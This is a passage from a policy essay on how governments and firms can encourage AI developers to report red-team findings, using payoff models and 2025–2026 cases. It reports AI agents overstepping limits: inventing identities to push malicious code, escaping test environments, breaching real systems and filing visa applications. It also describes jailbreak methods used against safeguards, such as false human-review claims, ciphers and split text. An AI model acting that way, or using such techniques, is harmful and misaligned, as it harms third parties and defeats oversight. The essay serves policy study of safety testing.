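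This seems to describe the large AI developers quite well, since they are big and sell similar chatbots. But the result depends on customers rewarding firms for sharing. If one firm's sharing reduces demand for the other's product, neither shares anything. Nobody has shown that people choose a chatbot because its developer exchanges jailbreaks with competitors, though a hospital or bank might care more than an ordinary user.

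Competition authorities should also worry about part of this incentive, because sharing in this model weakens price competition and lets both firms charge more. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that a little sharing is worthwhile but complete sharing is not, so their model cannot show how much sharing to expect in practice.

### Fines, and firms that stop testing

A legal duty to report can work without goodwill if firms that hide findings are likely enough to be caught and the fine is large enough. With a 10 per cent legal risk, reporting costs Fenwick 3 for the work and an average of 2 in legal losses, or 5 in total. If an agency has a 20 per cent chance of discovering a hidden finding, the fine must exceed 25 for reporting to be cheaper, because 20 per cent of 25 is 5. If the legal risk falls to 2 per cent, reporting costs 3.4 and the fine only has to exceed 17.

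Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, modelled a similar duty and concluded that regulators may find it hard to set a penalty that does more good than harm. The 2015 workshop version by Laube and Böhme gives the formula:

minimum chance of an audit = cost of disclosure ÷ (cost of disclosure + fine)

With a disclosure cost of 5 and a 20 per cent chance of an audit, this gives a minimum fine of 20. The fine is lower than 25 because, in this model, a firm that gets caught bears the disclosure cost as well as the fine. A regulator should use 25 unless getting caught also exposes the firm to the lawsuits and publicity it was trying to avoid.

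In their model, no firm reports without audits if disclosure costs it anything, however large the fine. If the fine equals the cost of disclosure, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees, so the regulator would need more than 40,000 audits. The number of audits is a much weaker objection for the largest AI models, because if the duty covered ten developers, the regulator would have to audit five.

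The audits themselves would be harder, though. Laube and Böhme assume that an audit finds every breach, but an auditor could spend a month with Heron 2 and miss the coursework disguise. They also assume that the authority turns reports into useful advice for other firms, but acknowledge that evidence for this is lacking. In their model, a duty to report works best when one firm's weakness endangers others, disclosure costs firms little, firms detect most of their own problems and the authority is good at passing on what it learns. AI developers probably meet the first condition, because many attacks work on several models. The others are doubtful or depend on how well governments design the scheme.

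A duty to report can also discourage firms from looking for problems. Suppose a test is worth 4 to Fenwick, costs 2 to run and has a 50 per cent chance of producing a reportable result. If a report costs 5, Fenwick can expect to lose 0.5 by running the test (4 − 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5), so it skips it. If a report costs 3.4, Fenwick can expect to gain 0.3, so it runs the test. Raising the fine for hiding results doesn't help, because a firm that hasn't run the test has no result to hide.

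Fining firms for dangers they didn't know about would change this. Suppose Fenwick skips the test and Heron has a 50 per cent chance of having the problem. If the problem exists, an agency has a 20 per cent chance of finding it and fining Fenwick 30. Skipping the test now costs Fenwick 3 on average, so it does better by testing and reporting, which leaves it at −0.5. The audits in Laube and Böhme's model have this effect because they cannot distinguish firms that hid a problem from firms that didn't know about it. A companion paper, Laube and Böhme (2015), *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, suggests that firms required to report breaches spend too much on detecting them and too little on preventing them.

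Both dangers are therefore real, and which one a firm faces depends on how the law is worded. Fining firms for not knowing about a problem also punishes a developer that tested competently and missed it. It would be fairer to have separate fines for hiding results and for skipping a minimum set of tests.

### What companies did with their White House pledges

By the middle of 2024, 16 companies had signed the voluntary commitments that the White House first secured in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. OpenAI had the highest score, 83 per cent, Apple had the lowest, 13 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Four of the questions concerned information sharing:

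- All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium.
- Nine companies (56.3 per cent) had shared information with other companies.
- Seven (43.8 per cent) belonged to a forum that shared information about risks.
- Two (12.5 per cent), OpenAI and Anthropic, had shared non-public information with the government.

Companies scored highest on the question they could satisfy by joining something. The two that earned points for sharing with government earned them by agreeing to give the institute access to their models, which doesn't prove that they shared any red-team results.

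A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a firm may have briefed officials in private. The scores also don't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent and the other signatories 40.7 per cent, but this gap is not clear evidence that membership helps, because the Forum's members include some of the world's richest companies. The comparison also partly measures membership itself, since the points for sharing information about risks went largely to members.

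The pledges were worded so vaguely that the scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of their answers. Wang and colleagues recommend pledges that specify exactly what a company will do, suit its role in the industry and let the public check the result. For example, companies could report on their progress six months after signing.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company promised four layers of control: technical controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee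 to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 pledges did, since at least five of the six are leading developers of large models. It does worse on the other two recommendations. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or test method, although the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Under the accord's four layers, no test results go to the government or the public. The auditors' reports could still become useful if a later rule required companies to share them. The accord's text allows for such a rule: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

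Pledges do little to keep firms reporting, but they could help a club get started. In the payoff table, the first firm to join loses because it cannot count on the others. A pledge that takes effect only once every named company has signed removes that risk. The White House had six leaders ready to sign the same document and could have included such a pledge in it.

### What members and governments can offer

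The six competitors in the Frontier Model Forum have kept taking part in its members-only exchange, which suggests they find it worthwhile. But without figures for each member's contributions, outsiders cannot tell whether some are free-riding.

Restricting access also leaves other developers' users exposed. If Fenwick isn't a member and nobody warns it about an attack on its released model, its customers are at risk because it didn't join. A scheme should restrict only routine material, such as collections of test prompts and trends across firms, and send urgent warnings to anyone who needs them.

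A government agency can offer help that a competitor cannot. It might repeat Fenwick's attack, tell the company whether criminals already use something similar, and lend it an expert in a field where the company has none. Developers have shown some interest in working with governments. According to a summary by the consultancy EY, CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several developers in May 2026, before Trump signed the order on early access, that would let it see their models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order in June.

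This is moderate evidence that developers will cooperate, but praise is easy to give, and firms may be trying to avoid stricter rules. The exchange is also hard for outsiders to judge. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the early-access framework because the government was receiving priority access to models through a confidential process. An agency that wants more reports could promise a written technical reply within 20 working days and publish how often it meets that deadline.

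### Contracts and insurance

Government buyers can make reporting a condition of a sale. Contracts already require American defence contractors to report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects certain sensitive information. An agency buying a chatbot could ask for the quarterly summary and proof that the developer has filed any full reports due.

In the model, a contract that earns Fenwick a profit of 6 is worth having even if reporting costs 5. The incentive has no effect on a developer that doesn't want government customers, and little effect on one so useful that the agency would buy from it anyway. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a token dollar, so they evidently wanted government customers. No one has yet tested whether a purchasing rule would produce better red-team reports. For a fair test, the buyer should check that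 the developer filed the report but ignore how bad the result was, because penalising bad results would reward firms for finding nothing.

Insurers could encourage reporting by charging less to cover a model that has been carefully tested and whose developer shares the results. With their own money at stake, they would have a reason to read the report closely. But they need data on past losses to set the discount, and little exists for the worst risks of advanced models. Some insurers have preferred to avoid covering AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

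Insurance can also discourage testing. Many liability policies exclude problems that the customer knew about before buying cover, so a firm could lose cover for problems its red team finds. A useful policy would cover problems the firm had reported and was fixing on schedule. Even then, the public would benefit only if the report also went to the testing body, so the discount should depend on that. Using insurance to reward red-team reporting is still mostly a proposal.

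### Lower penalties for firms that come forward

A firm that has already broken a reporting rule needs a reason to stop hiding the problem. Angelucci and Han modelled corporate crime and found that an authority can deter more of it, without more audits, by offering employees who confess a lower penalty than they would expect if they stayed silent. The offer makes the offence more tempting, but in their model it still reduces crime overall. They recommend such schemes for both employers and employees.

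Suppose Fenwick has missed its deadline and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and fined 40. Staying silent costs it 8 on average. Reporting late costs 5 plus a reduced fine, so Fenwick comes forward if the reduced fine is below 3. The agency should set the reduction in advance, because a firm cannot rely on one that officials might grant later.

Competition authorities have long used this approach against cartels, and the US Justice Department lets the first member to confess escape prosecution. It works particularly well there because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer hiding a finding has no such partner, but its employees could report it. Protecting employees who do so would make silence riskier for the company, so governments should combine these protections with leniency.

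### What the European Commission can do

The EU already backs a legal duty with large fines. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

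A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If an honest report cost it €5 million, the maximum fine would deter concealment even with a 1 per cent chance of detection, because the expected fine would be €6 million. The size of the fine is therefore less of a problem than whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to make detection a realistic threat. The Act also offers a form of reduced penalty, since the Commission must consider commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine.

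It is unclear how much the Commission has used these powers so far, and four months is too short for developers to judge their chances of being fined. Its enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act suggests that cases take time. The Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission imposed its first fine under it, €120 million on X, in December 2025. The powers may still affect behaviour before any fine is imposed, because a developer that receives a formal request for documents has to decide whether to risk a misleading answer.

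### What aviation's confidential reports achieved

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA removes identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. The FAA pays for the system but may not use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within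 ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation.

The system has collected about two million reports, which is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient and get something valuable in return. It is much weaker evidence that the reports made flying safer. Air travel became much safer in the following decades, but airlines also installed better equipment, including devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Because the reports are voluntary, NASA cannot use them to measure how often a particular mistake happens.

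AI developers differ from pilots in several ways that matter for a reporting scheme:

- A pilot mainly fears the FAA, which can promise leniency. Fenwick fears private lawsuits and state attorneys general, and no single agency can speak for them all.
- With hundreds of thousands of pilots, removing a name usually hides who wrote a report. With a handful of large developers, a description of the model may give the company away.
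- A report about a confusing chart helps other pilots and is useless to a criminal. A report about a jailbreak may help both.
- Voluntary reports in aviation supplement compulsory ones. Investigators examine every serious accident whether or not the crew has confessed.

The aviation system is therefore a better model for reports from individual testers and engineers than for reports from companies. An engineer who forgot to close a network port could report the mistake to a neutral body, with protection from punishment by her employer, and the body could add her report to hundreds of similar ones. It would need to keep the company's name secret as well as hers, or the company would soon work out who had reported the mistake.

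### Which incentives to use first

The designer should first make reporting less burdensome, because that improves every later step. The order below is a judgement based on the models and fairly thin evidence about AI.

1. **Cut the cost and the legal risk.** Use one form, signed confidentiality agreements and narrow legal protection. In the model, a firm that reports alone goes from −5 to −3.4.
2. **Give contributors something useful.** If the agency's technical reply is worth 1, the firm's loss falls to 2.4.
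3. **Start a club with a conditional pledge.** Routine material goes only to contributors, while urgent warnings go to everyone affected. If all five firms join, each gains 1.6.
4. **Add reporting to government contracts.** This reaches some firms that refuse to join the club.
5. **Make serious findings compulsory.** The law should include a minimum set of tests, fines for concealment and lower penalties for firms that come forward.

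The earlier steps allow a lower fine in the final one. If a firm loses 2.4 by reporting alone, a fine above 12 is enough at a 20 per cent chance of detection, compared with 25 at the start. The firm also has less reason to avoid testing. Insurance can be added when insurers have enough data to price it.

Critics could reasonably object that this sequence gives companies benefits first and imposes the duty to report last. Developers might accept the legal protection and then lobby against everything else. They have also had since 2023 to show that voluntary sharing can work, but by the end of 2024 only two of the 16 signatories had shown publicly that they shared non-public information with the government. Models are improving so fast that another year or two of voluntary steps would be a long delay.

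The best answer to this strong objection is to pass the protection and the duty in the same law, with the duty starting 12 months later. Agencies would use that year to test the form, hire staff and learn what a good report looks like. Companies would know the duty was coming, whatever happened to the club. If lawmakers cannot agree on the duty, they should at least give the protection an expiry date, so that companies have to return with evidence that they used it.

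Opponents of any duty to report worry about its effect on voluntary sharing. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, point out that enforcing compulsory disclosure could affect what firms disclose voluntarily. They write about company accounts, so the effect may differ for red-team results, but the Frontier Model Forum fears something similar. Limiting the duty to serious findings would leave firms free to share the rest voluntarily.

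The invented numbers may also make the voluntary steps look more promising than they are. If Fenwick's lawyers feared a loss of 500 instead of 20, a 2 per cent risk would mean an average loss of 10. Membership of the club, worth at most 4, and a helpful reply from the agency, worth 1, would offset no more than half of that. Such a firm would need stronger legal protection or a duty to report before the voluntary steps could work. To find out whether a firm is in this position, the designer can ask its lawyers how large a loss they fear before planning the other steps.

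## Checking reports and acting on them

Suppose Fenwick decides that reporting is worthwhile and sends CAISI its file on Heron 2. Until someone there repeats the attack, officials have to rely on the company's account of what it found and how well the fix works. If nobody does, Fenwick will have spent 125 hours on a report that doesn't protect anyone.

### From receipt to reply

An analyst at a testing body would handle the report in seven steps. The table gives a likely mistake at each step and the sign that would reveal it.

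| Step | What the analyst does | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Confirms receipt within one working day and gives a reference number and a name to call | The report sits in a shared inbox | The firm sends it again or asks who has it |
| Reproduce | Repeats the attack on the same version with the same safeguards | The firm has since changed the model, or her copy has different settings | Her success rate is far from the firm's |
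| Grade | Decides how much harm the attack could do, and to whom | She copies the firm's own rating | Her grades almost never differ from the firms' |
| Warn others | Sends the defensive version to developers who may have the same weakness | She waits for proof or for the firm's blessing | Criminals use the method elsewhere while the warning is still a draft |
| Confirm the fix | Checks what the firm changed and whether the change has reached every product | The firm repairs its website but not its programming interface | The old attack still works by another route |
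| Retest | Tries new variations on the repaired model | She repeats only the old wording | Outsiders soon report the same weakness again |
| Tell the reporter | Sends a written reply within 20 working days, with her own results | Secrecy rules stop her from saying anything useful | The firm's next report is shorter, or never comes |

An attack that seldom succeeds takes many attempts to reproduce. With the original filter, the attack on Heron worked in 23 per cent of attempts, so an analyst who tried it 20 times would almost certainly see it work. After the repair, new variations worked in 4.5 per cent of attempts. The analyst's chance of seeing no successes in 20 attempts would be 0.955^20, or about 40 per cent, and she might wrongly conclude that the fix was complete. She would need 66 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming that the attempts are independent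 and equally likely to work.

Her result may also differ greatly from the firm's figure. Suppose she writes 100 variations of her own and 12 succeed. If the true rate were 4.5 per cent, a result that high would occur well under 1 per cent of the time. Her variations may be better than Fenwick's, or she may have an older build or a badly connected filter, like the one at DEF CON. Only the first explanation would count against the repaired model, so she should call Fenwick before she grades the finding.

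### What CAISI and UK AISI found in 2025

The best documented exchanges between developers and governments took place in 2025, though nearly everything known about them comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer and websites for a customer. Early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the system was built, and they attacked the product after its release in July.

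The team found two new security flaws. In certain circumstances, these would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the customer on websites where she had logged in. CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

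An analyst who had stopped after her first look would have graded both flaws as harmless. A testing body should therefore keep its low-graded findings and recheck them when a new type of attack appears that might combine with them.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI on a different problem, the safeguards that stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. From May 2025 the company gave the institute:

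- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- the option of switching off some protections, to test the others separately.

The two teams met roughly once a week until August. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. UK AISI's more than a dozen detailed reports led to changes in the software, policy enforcement and filter training. OpenAI doesn't say how long these changes took, but it reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any harmful request, took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before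 they succeeded.

However, OpenAI had switched off its account-banning system during the tests and had shown the testers details that criminals would not have. This special access made the testing more productive, but some of the failures the testers found would have been much harder for an outsider to reach, so a grade that ignored the access would be too alarming.

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to spot and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similarly deep access, including models with no protection, a list of known weaknesses and the filters' live scores. The testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. They also disguised requests with ciphers, split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces, and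 built a program that gradually improved a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

Anthropic patched the false-review trick. But after one universal jailbreak, it rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack without fixing the wider class of weakness. The company doesn't say how long the rebuilding took. A standard should set different expectations for the two kinds of repair, because rewarding only speed would encourage firms to patch individual attacks and ignore the wider weakness.

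The institutes published almost nothing themselves. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* are short statements that refer readers to the companies' posts. Less than a year earlier, the same institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published a technical report, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records.

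The companies therefore chose what the public learned about their own weaknesses. Nothing suggests that they hid a serious one, but a company is likely to leave an unfixed flaw out of a blog post, sometimes for good security reasons. These exchanges are strong evidence that skilled officials with deep access can find problems that developers missed, but weaker evidence of how completely the developers fixed them.

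### When two developers tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own internal tests on each other's models, and both published the results. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount* calls this the first joint safety evaluation between major AI laboratories. Anthropic judged that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were "aligned as well or better than our own models overall", but the tests showed worrying behaviour in some of the models.

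A competitor has the skill to run such tests and a commercial reason to find faults. It also has a reason to soften its criticism, because the other company will test its model in turn. Each company used its own tests, so readers can't use the results to rank the models. Neither company could make the other fix anything, and neither had the intelligence about real attackers that a government can supply.

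The exercise was a useful extra check, and its results were made public, unlike most of what CAISI learns. A sharing club could copy it on a small scale by having each member try to reproduce one of another member's findings every quarter. This would be cheaper than a full evaluation, and a member whose findings could never be reproduced would become known for it.

### Review before release

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions of their models with weak safeguards or none, and officials can run tests in classified facilities. Specialists from other agencies can take part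 and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes.

The companies were vaguer about what they would provide. Rozen and Godoy reported for Reuters that Google DeepMind promised access to its "proprietary models" and data, while Microsoft spoke of building shared datasets but didn't say which models it would provide. xAI did not immediately reply.

Executive Order 14409 added a more secretive review the following month. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses classified cyber tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model before the public, so officials could have it more than 30 days before its public release.

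The order promises the developer little in return. Agencies share their assessments "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, points out that the order sets no deadlines for a response and leaves developers little room to challenge a decision based on classified evidence. The review could therefore omit the last of the seven steps, the one most likely to persuade a firm to submit another model.

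Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework for these reviews by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration then decided to give the details only to participating companies. The Next Web reports that the tests and the threshold are classified but the framework itself is not. An official said the government does not have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September.

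Critics have several objections to the White House keeping its AI framework private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that companies outside the process, researchers and American allies have to guess how it works. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports a warning that the government may be quietly choosing who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, argues that a hidden framework doesn't help anyone tell an implementation error from an unforeseeable problem with the model.

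The framework's scope is also hard to defend without an explanation. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define "state of the art". This excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall those copies or make people update them, so the period before release is its last real chance to fix a dangerous weakness. Officials may think open models aren't yet capable enough to matter, but they haven't said so publicly.

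The Semafor columnist who defended some secrecy also thinks there is little to hide yet, because nobody fully understands how these models work or how to certify one as safe. If he is right, publishing the procedure would do little harm. The government could keep its test questions and results classified and still publish who may take part, how long a review takes, what the developer gets back and how many models officials have reviewed, none of which would help an attacker.

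A bill from two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make the review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. The bill would solve the problem of the missing deadline, but an understaffed agency would let models through by running out of time.

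A government that relies on voluntary access to AI models can be refused it, as Britain recently was. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The previous model, Mythos 5, was involved in 17 of the actions. In one run, an agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm.

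There is little evidence that Anthropic left UK AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 to punish it for an awkward report. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected American organisations, but it had restricted Mythos 5 in much the same way and UK AISI still got to test it. Neither side has explained the difference. Anthropic's own tests found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with its predecessor. A testing body should confirm such an improvement before release, but UK AISI had no opportunity to do so.

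### When governments withhold results

Governments can also withhold findings. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise that NIST ran with the testing organisation Humane Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, citing a WIRED investigation, reports that the researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The targets included Meta's open model Llama, a service that generates video avatars, and a product meant to protect other AI systems.

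Some of the results would have helped other developers. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, which suggests that its safeguards worked less well outside English. Other developers could have quickly tested their own models in those languages. The exercise also tested NIST's risk framework. Participants found some of its categories too vague to use, and knowing this would have helped anyone writing a standard.

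The organisers completed a report, but NIST did not publish it. Several people told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. One participant suspected political hostility to work on diversity, and another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive remains unconfirmed. Company representatives who attended could have shared the findings with their employers, but developers that were not represented did not receive them.

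In November 2026 Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI too had stopped publishing its research, and that it had no permanent director. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope the connection will bring more money to the centre, whose annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

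Some of the centre's work is public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre, tried on about 30 models and released in October. A public test like this is useful, but it doesn't show what CAISI found in a particular company's unreleased model or whether the company fixed it.

Officials shouldn't be able to delay publishing the results of a government exercise because the timing is inconvenient. The standard could apply the 90-day limit suggested for company findings to government exercises, and let an inspector outside the agency read the reason for any delay. When outside researchers take part in an exercise, their contracts should let them publish a version without working attacks if the agency misses the deadline.

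### When the test itself is faulty

An analyst can follow every step and still be wrong if the original test didn't work as the testers believed. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems from test environments run by outside companies. A commentary in SC Media describes one case, in which a model trying to solve a hacking puzzle published a malicious package to a public software library, and real computers downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

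OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in a test run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Its staff told the model that it had no internet access, but it did. The target's invented name happened to match that of a real website, and the model broke into that site while treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. Meta also disclosed in August that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan reported.

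Faults like these can make a report overstate a model's skill, because a model with internet access that the testers don't know about can look up an answer they believe it worked out alone. They also make the model's conduct hard to interpret. An agent that attacks a real company, believing it to be invented, may have followed its instructions, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face breach escaped from OpenAI's closed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Officials would learn very little from a form that recorded both simply as "model attacked a real organisation".

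The rates are just as easy to misread. Anthropic's review found three cases in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, while UK AISI found unauthorised actions in one run in 12. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, so the gap reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the models. Anthropic's review could also have missed cases that its logs and search methods didn't reveal.

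SC Media's columnist proposes that every test should leave a dated "receipt". It would allow a later check if it recorded:

- the version of the test software and environment
- the network rules that were actually in force, rather than the ones the contract promised
- the list of permitted targets, and whether anyone had checked that their names were not real
- the model's version and which safeguards were on
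- whether other customers shared the same equipment
- the dates, and where the full logs are.

The proposal would also require evaluators to warn every customer whose tests went through a faulty environment, even if the fault was found during somebody else's test. A customer could then ask which of its old results were affected. Without such records, staff would have to reconstruct months of tests from logs that may no longer exist. A testing body should ask for the receipt with every full report. If a fault in the environment emerges later, it should mark the finding as doubtful but not delete it.

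A review covers only the tests that somebody thinks to include. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department in October that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and the rest in August. Officials processed none of them. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that companies must disclose and remedy security incidents. Its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, so nobody has the stated job of checking that companies fix the problems.

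### Outside verification

Independent researchers could reconstruct much of the Hugging Face breach because detailed records of the agents' activity had survived. Hugging Face also recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own evidence. Two records held by organisations with different interests are a much better check than one, since OpenAI could not secretly omit an action that Hugging Face had logged.

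Most red-team findings have no victim, so there is no second record to check them against. Even for the breach, METR and Redwood had limited time and access. Their review is good evidence about what the agents did in one week of July, but it can't show whether OpenAI found every other incident.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can watch tests as they happen instead of waiting for a finished report. But as the Associated Press points out, the companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them. The pledges would be stronger if the contracts ran for a fixed term that the company could not shorten and gave the evaluators access to the logs of every test.

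Access to all the logs matters because a small random sample can reveal common omissions but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose a firm leaves its filter failures out of its reports, and 5 per cent of its test logs contain one. An evaluator who reads 60 randomly chosen logs has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one. If she were looking for three escapes in 141,000 runs, a sample of 60 logs would give her only about a 0.13 per cent chance of finding any. To find rare events, she needs to search every log with software, using search terms she chooses herself.

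Illinois will require outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, under SB 315. This is stronger than a pledge because a company can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. But the audits are more than a year away, and their value will depend on whether auditors repeat tests and read raw logs or mostly confirm that the right documents exist. OpenAI would rather have the federal government lead, and argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state can fully match federal expertise and access, and that CAISI should become stronger. This is a reasonable argument about national security testing, though a developer might also prefer one federal tester to a series of state auditors.

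Somebody should check the government's tests as well. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both helps to set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, which hosts CERT/CC. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking.

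Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He may well be right about most private firms, though the research centres would address part of his objection. But outside testers could check the government's review without replacing it. A centre that repeated one government evaluation in ten could show whether officials' results were reliable.

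### Measuring whether the scheme works

The number of reports is the simplest figure to publish, but it is almost useless on its own. A rise could mean that models have become more dangerous, that firms test more or trust the agency more, or that several firms reported the same jailbreak. A fall could mean that models are safer or that firms test less thoroughly. CAISI's figure of more than 40 evaluations has a similar limitation, because it leaves out how many evaluations found weaknesses and how many of those weaknesses the developers fixed.

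An invented example shows how badly the total can mislead.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 40 | 80 |
| Findings reproduced | 30 | 32 |
| Reproduced findings fixed within 90 days | 24 | 20 |
| Warnings sent to other developers | 10 | 12 |
| Warnings that led another firm to act | 6 | 3 |

The share of reports that analysts reproduced fell from 75 to 40 per cent, and the share of reproduced findings that firms fixed on time fell from 80 to about 63 per cent. Duplicates or poor reports have probably overwhelmed the staff, and the scheme protects fewer people than before. An official who wanted more money could still announce that reporting had doubled.

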